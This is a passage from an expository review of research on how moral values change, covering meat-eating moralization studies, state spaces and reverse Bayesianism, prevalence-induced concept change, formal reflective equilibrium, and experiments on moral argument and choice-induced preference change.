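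*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) followed people while their views were changing. In the first study, 611 psychology students in Toronto answered up to three questionnaires during a course whose professor often discussed animal suffering. In two online studies, 239 and 350 meat-eaters attended three sessions where they watched videos about the suffering of farm animals and four others where they answered questionnaires. The second online study included only frequent meat-eaters who said at the start that eating meat was not at all immoral.

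Participants rated how much their position on eating meat reflected their moral convictions. They also rated how tasty they found meat, how much they thought animals suffered, and how much guilt, disgust and similar emotions they felt about eating meat. Other questions measured *moral piggybacking*, in which a person connects a new issue with moral principles she already holds.

Of the 135 students who completed all three questionnaires, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, 40 had already seen it that way, and 47 hardly changed. In the first online study, 57 of the 239 participants came to see it as more of a moral issue, with their ratings rising by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale from one questionnaire to the next. Another 136 moved slightly in the opposite direction. At the end, average willingness to become vegetarian was 2.7 out of 5 in the first group and 1.3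 in the second. These ratings measure only stated intentions, and the researchers did not check whether the changes lasted after the videos ended.

A simple account based on information does not easily explain the 136 people whose concern fell, since evidence that animals suffer should not make someone less concerned about eating them. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the decline to people's resistance to obvious pressure. But this group's score fell by only 0.05 points per questionnaire, and some of the decline may be noise because the researchers grouped people by how their answers had changed.

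In all three studies, people whose rating of meat's taste fell tended to moralize more. This is another sign that the taste score may not be fixed, unless people who called meat less tasty only meant that they felt less like eating it.

### Salience or new belief

The student's choice can depend on both salience and belief. Suppose suffering gives meat a score of −3 only if the animal suffered, and she weights this score by the probability that it did. If she puts the chance at 30 per cent, making suffering salient lowers meat's total from 3 to 2.1, which still beats lentils at 1. If she puts it at 90 per cent but suffering is not salient, the total stays at 3. She chooses lentils only if she puts the chance at 90 per cent and suffering is salient, which lowers meat's total to 0.3. A film about farms can change both salience and belief within half an hour, so researchers have to measure them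 separately.

The last of Feinberg and colleagues' studies comes closest to separating them, because every questionnaire included six questions about how much animals suffer. People whose belief in this suffering grew stronger also moralized more. But when the analysis included emotions and piggybacking, the coefficient for belief fell from 0.10 to 0.03 and was no longer significant. The coefficients for emotions and piggybacking were 0.16 and 0.44. People with similar beliefs about suffering therefore moralized to different degrees, depending on how eating meat made them feel and whether they connected it with their principles. Dietrich and List's model would predict this if emotions and piggybacking make known facts salient.

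A Bayesian can read the same figures differently. Feinberg and colleagues themselves suggest that a stronger belief in suffering leads to guilt and piggybacking, which lead to moralization. If so, new information may start the process, and an analysis that holds the later steps constant will hide the information's effect. The participants may also have learned things that the six questions did not cover, such as how common cruel practices are. Everyone in the online studies watched the videos, so there is no comparison group.

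The large coefficient for piggybacking also calls for some caution. The student study measured piggybacking by asking how far the professor's remarks made people think about their own morality, which is close to asking whether they saw meat as a moral issue. Feinberg and colleagues reply that the two sets of answers correlated only moderately at first, at about 0.4, so participants did not treat them as the same question.

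An earlier experiment that Feinberg and colleagues describe gives better evidence about cause. Wisneski and Skitka (2017) showed people disgusting pictures. Those who saw pictures related to abortion came to see abortion as more of a moral issue, while those who saw unrelated pictures did not, so disgust alone was not enough. Most adults already know roughly what an abortion involves, so the pictures may have drawn attention to familiar facts rather than taught new ones. To find out, the experimenters would have to ask people what they believed about abortion before and after they saw the pictures.

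## New concepts and new ways of dividing possibilities

A person has to divide a situation into alternatives before she can compare them, and two people reading the same menu may divide it differently. Sometimes she also encounters a possibility she had no concept for.

### Meat or dairy

Aronowitz argues that some of what a person values lies in how they divide up possibilities. In one example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely meant to live by religious law, but later became an atheist and stopped caring about rules such as separating meat from dairy. She still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch, counts each day from sunset, and thinks of the Sabbath as separate from the rest of the week. On Aronowitz's view, Masha still values part of her former life as well as her secular one, whereas most people would say that she values a secular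 life and has kept some old habits.

A *state space* is the way a decision-maker divides the world and her own options into distinct possibilities. Masha, for example, has the concept of spicy food but doesn't use it to plan her meals. She could have asked "spicy or mild?" and ended up with a different lunch. A person's state space therefore uses only some of the concepts she has.

Aronowitz argues against the view that to value something is just to experience reward in situations connected with it. First, a person's state space carries information about her values that her current rewards do not. Second, this extra information has causes that an observer can understand, such as Masha's upbringing, so it is not random. Third, if both claims are true, the state space cannot merely reflect current reward, and the best explanation is that it is part of the person's valuing.

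The argument applies only to minds with limited capacity. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an ideal agent would rate an act the same no matter how she divided the possibilities.

### The worth of a representation

The rival view is that people divide up possibilities in whatever way best serves their current goals. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give a formula for this. If c is a simplified picture of a task and π_c is the best plan that a person can make with it, then

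worth of c = U(π_c) − C(c)

U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real world, rather than in the picture. C(c) is the mental effort of using the picture, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of cause-and-effect relationships in it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking. This makes planning easy, but she may hit another car in the passing lane.

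A similar calculation shows what is odd about Masha. Suppose a canteen has four dishes, and she would rate her enjoyment of the spicy meat dish as 8, the spicy dairy dish as 6, the mild dairy dish as 4 and the mild meat dish as 2. She chooses a category in advance and takes whichever dish in it the cook happens to serve. Each distinction she uses lowers her total by 1.5.

| How she divides the dishes | Enjoyment from the best plan | Cost | Worth |
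|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Meat or dairy | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Spicy or mild | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Both distinctions | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If Masha's state space reflected only her current rewards, she would ask "spicy or mild?". Asking her actual question is worse than not dividing the dishes at all. The question made sense when she kept the law, because breaking the law would have mattered to her far more than the effort of keeping track.

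Aronowitz accepts that the formula works for some artificial agents. A designer who builds robots for hedge mazes can set the reward first and then work out the best state space for it. A robot that trims hedges must represent their height, while one that only has to escape needs just a floor plan. An observer who saw only the two state spaces could guess each robot's goal, but she would learn nothing that wasn't already in the rewards.

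Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify this way. In their first experiment, 161 people navigated twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth representing according to the model. Another experiment used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. The model predicted how well 78 people remembered the obstacles and accounted for their answers better than any of ten alternatives, including simple visual cues.

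These results show that people can fit a representation to a goal within seconds. But the experimenters supplied the goal, and every maze was new, so participants had no old way of dividing it to reuse. Masha has planned lunch thousands of times, and reusing an old question would be easier for her than working out the best one each day. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good representations, and inherited habits could be part of the answer.

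### Where the divisions come from

Aronowitz argues that things besides current reward shape state spaces, citing research on *event segmentation*, the way people break a continuous stream of experience into separate events. People largely agree on where one event ends and the next begins, in some cases even across cultures. Their values differ much more, so the shared boundaries, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, probably do not come from each person's rewards. The boundaries also affect memory, since a reminder works better within an event than across a boundary, even when the same amount of time has passed.

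Some boundaries vary with a person's background. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often cover the whole movement with one verb. In an experiment that Aronowitz cites, Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when the movement changed direction.

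Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values survive in a person's present state space, which is the claim that matters most for Masha. She infers it from two better-supported findings, that people store event boundaries in memory and that stored memories can be slow to change. This slowness may be sensible, because rebuilding a state space after every change of values would take a lot of effort, which would be wasted if the old values came back.

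The language experiment shows that something other than reward can shape people's divisions, but not that the divisions contain values. French speakers presumably don't care more than German speakers about changes of direction, even if they divide events differently. A division can also outlast the concern behind it. A man who spent ten years in prison may still divide his day by the roll-calls, although he no longer has reason to fear missing one. The division shows what used to matter to him, and the dispute is over whether it also shows what matters to him now.

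Aronowitz's case for a present value depends partly on how people may correct themselves. She imagines Zaid, who has never cared about birds but spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to make the same distinctions when he plans. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, since it is better to have coherent values. If values were only explicit rewards, sorting things this way would simply be a mistake. Masha could likewise resolve her conflict either by dropping the old question or by taking the old concern more seriously. Aronowitz is not sure people will find her verdict about Zaid intuitive.

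The story is psychologically plausible. Someone who keeps noticing birds has many chances to feel pleased or upset at what happens to them. But then Zaid's new state space would be a cause of his caring about birds, and he might not care until the feelings came. Masha's case raises the same difficulty. If she felt uneasy about giving up her question, a defender of the reward theory could treat the unease as a sign of what she values, but if she felt no unease, her asking it would be hard to distinguish from a habit. Aronowitz's claim that state spaces influence what people do, and perhaps what they come to value, is better supported than her claim that they are already a form of valuing.

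### Discovering a possibility

Masha and Zaid know all the distinctions they could make. Someone who discovers a possibility for the first time has to give it a probability, which Bayes' rule does not supply. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for her other beliefs. When she gives the new possibility a probability of q, she scales down each old probability by the same proportion:

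P_new(A) = (1 − q) × P_old(A)

The old probabilities therefore keep their ratios when a new possibility is added. Suppose the student thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the animal in her burger lived tolerably and a 0.4 chance that it suffered. A friend then tells her that some companies grow meat from cells in a tank, which had never occurred to her. If she gives a probability of 0.2 to her burger having been made this way, the other two probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, and the first is still one and a half times the second.

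The rule doesn't determine the probability of 0.2 or how much she should value the new outcome. Before her friend spoke, she was indifferent between the burger and the lentils, given her original utilities of 10 for meat from an animal that lived tolerably, −10 for meat from one that suffered and 2 for lentils. If meat from a tank has utility u, the burger is now worth 0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × (−10) + 0.2u, or 1.6 + 0.2u. She should order the burger if u is more than 2 and the lentils if u is less, but she has never had to consider how much she values meat from a tank.

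Karni and Vierø do constrain her preferences in one way, by assuming that her ranking of lotteries stays the same whatever set of acts she is considering. She must still prefer tolerably raised meat to lentils, but tank-grown meat could come anywhere in her ranking. Karni and Vierø (2016) later let people expect discoveries and assign a utility to outcomes they cannot yet imagine, which may not exist. This can represent someone who dreads surprises, but we can infer little from that general dread about how she will feel about a particular burger.

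Even the rule about probabilities is controversial. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Suppose the student put the chance of suffering at 0.4 mainly because the burger was so cheap. Then it occurs to her that the university might subsidise the canteen. The low price is now weaker evidence of a cruel farm, so the ratio of the chance of suffering to the chance of a tolerable life should fall. A defender can reply that she has done two things, first adding a possibility and then reconsidering her evidence, and that the rule covers only the first. But if so, the rule explains less, since people often think of a new possibility because it would account for something.

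Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the theory so that discovering a new outcome can rule out some states the person had thought possible. This change would not help with the subsidy, because the subsidy rules out nothing about the farm.

### Old concepts in new cases

A defender of fixed preferences would say the student can work out u from what she already values. De Font-Reaulx needed no new value to know he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. If the student avoids meat only because animals suffer, she should be happy to eat meat from a tank.

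But she may have several reasons for avoiding meat. Perhaps she objects to both the suffering and the killing, and also finds flesh disgusting. As long as all meat came from animals, she never had to ask which of these mattered most, and no one could have worked it out from a complete record of the meals she had ordered. The people in Rozin and colleagues' study who disliked the thought of a drop of meat broth in their soup might well refuse meat grown in a tank too.

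The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. He is mainly concerned with machines that learn a goal from a limited set of examples, but people and institutions face the same problem.

Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. This caused little difficulty until aeroplanes were invented, when a flight across the country became a trespass on every property below. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that "common sense revolts at the idea" of the countless lawsuits that would otherwise follow.

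Sotala suggests that the new definition seemed right because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A utility function that recorded only a preference for owning the air at every height could not have supported that judgment, because it would have left out why anyone wanted to own the air. The case fits his reading. Causby, the landowner, was a chicken farmer whose hens panicked and died when military planes flew just above his barn. The Court agreed that such low flights had taken something from him, since a landowner owns at least as much of the air as he can use together with the land.

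Landowners' reasons were fairly easy to work out, and Congress could weigh them against travellers' interests. A person's own reasons may be less settled. If the student has never had to separate suffering from killing, there may be no fact about which she cared about more. Her decision about the tank would then partly create a new value, even if it felt like discovering what she had always thought.

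### When examples become rare

People can also change what a concept covers without inventing a new one. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked students to judge whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, their concept of blue narrowed.

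In another experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 research proposals, which other people had already rated. In one acceptable proposal, participants would list the cities they most wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start. The other students, for whom the share stayed at a third, did not change.

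The students' concern for research participants may not have changed. But if "unethical" carries a bad feeling, as concept-level theories suggest, widening the concept extends that feeling to new cases. A student could start to mind the itching plant within an hour, though nobody had rewarded her, argued with her or told her anything new about it.

Bayesian updating does not easily explain this widening. As unethical proposals become rarer, a Bayesian should think the next doubtful proposal less likely to be unethical, and should approve more doubtful proposals. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that standard Bayesian models do not predict the widening. They also trained a small neural network on a series of cases in which one category became rare, and it leaned towards the common category rather than widening the rare one.

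Albrecht and Spektor discuss one explanation, *range-frequency theory*, in which a judgment depends partly on where a case lies between the extremes a person has seen and partly on how it ranks among the cases they have seen. Suppose the two factors count equally, and the itching plant lies halfway between the mildest proposal and the worst. At first it is also worse than about half of the proposals, so its score is 0.5. Later, only 4 per cent of proposals are clearly unethical. If the rest divide evenly between acceptable and ambiguous, the plant is now worse than about 72 per cent of them, and its score rises to (0.5 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.61. A student who rejects everything above 0.55 would therefore accept the plant at first and reject it later.

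The theory also implies that researchers could undo the effect by adding terrible proposals. If these widened the range until the plant lay only 28 per cent of the way up, its score would return to 0.5. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari found in 2022 that widening the range this way reduced or removed the effect. They add that it is unclear whether the original change lasts once the surrounding cases change back.

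*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the colour and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. As blue dots became rare, the share who called a certain purplish dot blue rose from 19 to 73 per cent among younger adults and from 30 to 58 per cent among older adults. In the ethics task, only the younger adults showed a significant effect.

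Devine and colleagues also applied a model by Robert Wilson, in which people judge each case in contrast to recent ones but also tend to repeat their recent answers. Under this model, a run of harmless proposals would make the next doubtful one look worse, though the effect might not last after the run ends. In the colour task, older adults repeated their answers more, which may be why their concept of blue changed less.

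The effect may also weaken as the time between judgments grows. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, it was smallest for the research proposals, which were about five seconds apart, whereas the dots were less than a second apart. If a gap of a few seconds weakens the effect, it may explain little about changes that take decades. They mention that a 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, whereas today the concept can include making too little eye contact. People might have widened the concept because attacks became rarer, but they might also have learned more about what hurts others or listened to those who complained.

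Feedback can reverse the effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to identify a lesion as diseased if disease was rare. Without feedback this reluctance disappeared, and a slight shift the other way was not statistically significant. Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but an ethics committee has no such test for whether the itching plant was unethical, so its members have to rely on one another's arguments.

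## Argument, counterexamples and coherence

An ethics committee can check its verdicts against one another and against its own principles. If a principle condemns a proposal that every member finds harmless, either the principle or the verdict has to change. Philosophers call the systematic version of this *reflective equilibrium*. In the method described by *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), a person tries to sum up her initial views in a few principles, then adjusts the views and the principles to each other until they agree. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics to justify his theory of justice.

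The initial views can be general or about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines a judgment as anything the person actually thinks, however general, and a principle as a proposed way of representing what she thinks.

### A formal model

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium leave open how to choose the principles and when to stop. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into rules that a computer can follow. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles, together with everything that follows from them.

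In a hypothetical example with the same logical structure as one of their test cases, the student from the canteen considers two principles. The suffering principle is that eating something is wrong if and only if an animal suffered for it. The killing principle is that eating something is wrong if someone killed an animal for it. She assumes oysters feel nothing and doesn't know whether a hunted deer suffers.

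| Food | Her initial judgment | Suffering principle | Killing principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs from caged hens | Wrong | Wrong | No verdict |
| Oysters | Fine | Fine | Wrong |
| Factory-farmed pork | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A hen killed painlessly after a good life | Wrong | Fine | Wrong |
| Wild venison | Wrong | No verdict | Wrong |

The model rates each combination of theory and commitments by a weighted sum of three scores:

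Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the theory matches her current commitments. It equals 1 − (penalties / 7)², where 7 is the number of sentences (five judgments and two principles). The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she doesn't yet accept. *Faithfulness* uses the same formula to compare her current commitments with her initial ones. The penalty is 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, and 0 for each new one. *Systematicity* is higher for theories that derive a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((principles − 1) / consequences)², where the consequences include the principles, so any theory with a single principle scores 1.

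The student first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z. She then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

| Step | Revision | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts the killing principle, plus a separate principle that eggs from caged hens are wrong | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
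| 2 | Accepts all the theory's consequences, including that oysters are wrong | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops the separate principle about eggs | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stops having a view about eggs | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In the first step, the killing principle alone would leave too many of her judgments unexplained, so she adds a principle just for eggs. Once she has turned against oysters, the killing principle fits her other judgments so well that the extra principle no longer justifies the loss of simplicity. She then gives up her view about eggs, because account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If faithfulness had a little more weight, she would have kept that view even though her theory could not explain it.

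The process always ends, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations to try. But where it ends depends partly on chance. In the first step, the suffering principle plus a separate principle about venison would have scored the same, and the model breaks such ties at random. If it had picked that pair, the student would have come to think that eating the hen was fine and stopped having a view about venison. Two students with the same initial judgments and the same standards could therefore end up disagreeing about hens and oysters. If the student had thought from the start that eating the hen was fine, there would have been no tie, and she would have ended with the suffering principle.

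She can also get stuck at a combination she could improve only by changing both sides at once, because she revises one side at a time. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs reached the highest possible score. With 500 random choices of weights, 88 per cent did. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, of a whole community. Its members seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even though each was certain to reach one.

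The method can also overturn a principle. Suppose another student accepts the killing principle, but thinks eating oysters is fine and eating factory-farmed pork or eggs from caged hens is wrong. Oysters are a counterexample to her principle. In the model, she gives up the killing principle and adopts the suffering principle, which accounts for all three verdicts.

The model covers what philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, principles and judgments must also fit background theories, such as a theory about which animals feel pain. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies reflective equilibrium to training language models, credits the philosopher Norman Daniels with the distinction.

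### Differences from Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating normally treats the evidence as fixed, whereas in reflective equilibrium people can revise the evidence too, as the student revised the judgment about oysters. Bayes' rule also gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, and it never breaks ties at random.

The two also differ over what a counterexample does. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that her principles imply, so nobody could surprise her by pointing out that the killing principle condemns oysters. Real people don't work out all the consequences of what they believe, so they can change their minds just by thinking of a case.

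A Bayesian who treats moral judgments as noisy measurements of moral truth could also dismiss the judgment about oysters as an error. But like the former dancer, she cannot independently check how often her reactions mislead her. Reflective equilibrium has a similar gap, because somebody has to set the three weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether they should depend on the method itself, the topic or the individual. Critics such as Richard Brandt have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, but in this model that depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

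The student's initial judgments fitted both principles equally well, so nothing in them could have determined which one she held. This makes it hard to maintain, as defenders of fixed preferences might, that she has only discovered which principle she held all along.

### Beliefs that settle together

Some psychologists think people do something similar without following any method. In their 2016 article *Deontological Coherence*, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued that people reach moral judgments by *constraint satisfaction*. Principles, verdicts and beliefs about the facts support or oppose one another, and all shift together until they conflict as little as possible. Influence runs both ways, so a verdict can change the beliefs that led to it.

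For a small hypothetical network, suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. A number represents how strongly someone accepts each of three ideas. It depends on the support the idea has on its own and on how strongly she accepts the ideas linked to it:

- J, "taking the organs is wrong": J = 0.7 − 0.4P + 0.4R
- P, "always save the most lives": P = 0.6 − 0.4J
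- R, "nobody may treat a person as spare parts": R = 0.2 + 0.4J

The network recalculates the numbers until they stop changing.

| Idea | Support on its own | After settling |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the organs is wrong | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Always save the most lives | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Nobody may treat a person as spare parts | 0.20 | 0.52 |

She now believes much more strongly in the principle about spare parts, and may well give it as the reason for her verdict. But the verdict strengthened the principle (0.4 × 0.79 = 0.32) more than the principle strengthened the verdict (0.4 × 0.52 = 0.21). If instead the principle of saving the most lives had 0.9 of its own support and the verdict only 0.3, the verdict would fall to 0.03 and the principle of saving the most lives would stay at 0.89.

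Holyoak and Dan Simon found signs of this two-way influence in experiments from 1999, in which people decided a libel case about a message on an electronic bulletin board. Participants first rated their agreement with general claims relevant to the case, including claims about whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. After reaching a verdict, they agreed more with the claims that favoured it and less with those that did not. People who had started with mixed opinions ended with opinions that nearly all supported the same verdict.

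### A single counterexample

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the transplant case to test whether one story can weaken people's belief in the principle that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people say they strongly agree with this principle, yet nearly everyone refuses to take the patient's organs.

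In the first experiment, 195 people judged six stories online. For about half, the last story was the transplant case, and for the others it had nothing to do with morality. Everyone then marked how much they agreed with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember their answer. About six hours later, 67 people came back, judged four unrelated stories and rated the principle again. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 after the delay.

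A second experiment, with a final sample of 117, gave similar results. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had not read the transplant case would agree more with the principle 82 per cent of the time straight afterwards and 80 per cent of the time six hours later, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Among participants who first rated the principle in the second session, the figure was 67 per cent. Those of them who had read the case seem to have revised the principle without anyone asking about it or pointing out the conflict.

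About two-thirds of the people who began each experiment did not return. Their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who returned, so dropout probably did not cause the effect. But six hours is short compared with how long people can hold a moral conviction, and nobody measured whether participants behaved differently.

The results are hard to reconcile with the view that only information changes preferences, because an invented story about a surgeon gives no new information about the world. Horne and colleagues suggest that the story brings several beliefs to mind at once, and people then notice that these beliefs conflict. They also acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of killing when they first read "whatever means necessary". If so, these participants learned from the story what they were agreeing to, but their values did not change.

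Research on language gives some support to this second reading. Lerner and a co-author (2013) discuss evidence that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs" (male ducks don't). Someone who agrees that one should *always* save the most lives may likewise mean only that it is usually a good idea. They use this evidence to argue against philosophers who think that when a principle conflicts with a verdict about a case, we should normally revise the verdict.

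### Reasons that come after the verdict

Jonathan Haidt would explain the transplant experiment differently. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, his 2001 article on the social intuitionist model, he argued that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been ..." (quoted in Stanley, 2019). On this account, participants recoiled from killing the patient and then adjusted the principle to fit their reaction. Horne and colleagues cannot exclude this, because they looked for changes in the principle and not in the verdict. Cases where a principle overturns an intuition would distinguish the two explanations, but Haidt expects such cases to be rare.

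Haidt thinks one person's reasons can change another's mind by triggering new intuitions, and that people also pick up verdicts from friends without hearing any reasons. He doubts that people often reason their way to a new verdict alone.

Haidt's best-known example is a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. Both enjoy it, they keep it secret, and they feel closer afterwards. Most people say that this was wrong and mention birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, some say that they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as a sign that their judgment had never come from the reasons they gave.

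Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that people believe the story. In their experiments, participants tended not to accept the story's premise that the siblings' act was harmless. Someone who thinks the act would probably damage the siblings' relationship has a good reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer dismisses that reason. Stanley and two co-authors found that people judged such acts more harshly the more likely they thought the acts had been to cause harm. Drawing attention to what might have gone wrong also made their judgments harsher. Most people would similarly condemn a drunk driver who got home safely.

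In 2020, Cillian McHugh and his co-workers defended dumbfounding by arguing that agreeing with a reason suggested by a researcher is poor evidence that the reason produced the verdict. They asked whether participants could also state the reason themselves and apply it consistently to other cases. Few could, and by this standard some participants were still dumbfounded. The standard is demanding, however, because many people apply a principle inconsistently even when it does guide them. The story of Julie and Mark therefore supports Haidt's model much less than it first seemed to, though it doesn't show that reasoning produced the verdicts either.

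Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski tested whether thinking about reasons changes moral judgments. The final samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, who each judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some participants to think about the reasons for their answers and others to rely on intuition. In all three experiments, those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms. They gave more weight to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, another group was told to think about their intuitions and showed no such increase. Differences in the time participants spent did not consistently account for the results.

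If people reasoned only to defend verdicts they had already reached, an instruction to think about reasons should have changed little. Haidt could reply that people who expect to justify themselves pick the answer that is easiest to defend, and a norm such as "do not lie" is easy to cite. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so they can't tell whether good arguments had more effect than bad ones.

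Experiments have compared the effects of AI advice given with and without arguments. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that people who read ChatGPT's advice about a trolley dilemma tended to move towards its verdict, although most said they would have judged the same way without it. Their 2025 paper, *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments with or without Justification*, reports that people followed advice just as readily without reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. They suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a hard choice. This fits Haidt's claim that people adopt other people's verdicts, but someone's verdict on one dilemma is weak evidence of what they will care about a month later.

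### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Giving up a burger at lunch requires a sacrifice that changing one's mind about an imaginary surgeon does not. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer compared what students bought on campus before and after a lesson about meat. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

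In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

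The three philosophers reported a follow-up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, first published in 2021. In it, 730 students read and discussed an argument by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a film with footage of factory farms. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 per cent before the lesson to 54 per cent a few days after it. Among 113 students whose receipts were available, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases. It did not fall among 226 students who had not had the lesson, though the researchers had not randomly assigned students to that group.

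Rachels starts from a principle that most readers already accept, that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason. He then argues that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for the suffering on factory farms. A reader who agrees has to keep the principle and give up her judgment that an ordinary burger is fine, which is the reverse of what happened in the transplant experiment. If people reasoned only to defend their existing judgments, students who liked burgers should have found a way around the argument. Many did, but the rest were numerous enough to change what the group bought.

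The lesson included more than an argument. Students discussed it with classmates and a teaching assistant, and Haidt's model allows for change through conversation. Reading about factory farms may also have upset them or taught them new facts. The film had no detectable effect on their opinions, which suggests that vivid pictures were not essential, although meat purchases may have fallen more among those who saw it. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors say they do not know which part of the teaching changed behaviour.

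Opinions also changed more than purchases did. In the follow-up, more than half of the students called factory-farmed meat unethical after the lesson, but only 39 per cent anonymously pledged to avoid it for the next 24 hours.

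## Choices and commitments that create preferences

People usually explain choices by preferences, but some psychologists think choices can also change preferences. For example, a student who keeps a pledge to avoid meat for a day acts as if she cares about animals, and on this view, refusing a burger that day can make her want it less. If these psychologists are right, a person could come to hold a value partly by acting on it.

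### Rating, choosing and rating again

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. He then let each woman choose one of two of these products as payment, put it with her belongings and asked her to rate all eight again.

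In one group of 27 women, who chose between products they had rated almost equally, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. Women who were simply given a product did not come to like it more. Brehm explained the change with *cognitive dissonance*, a theory his adviser Leon Festinger had recently developed. A woman who takes the toaster still knows what was good about the radio. This makes her uncomfortable, and she feels better if she thinks more of the toaster and less of the radio.

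### How ratings can spread apart when preferences stay the same

Psychologists accepted this interpretation for about fifty years. Then Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings would move apart even if choosing had no effect. Ratings are inexact, so a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed.

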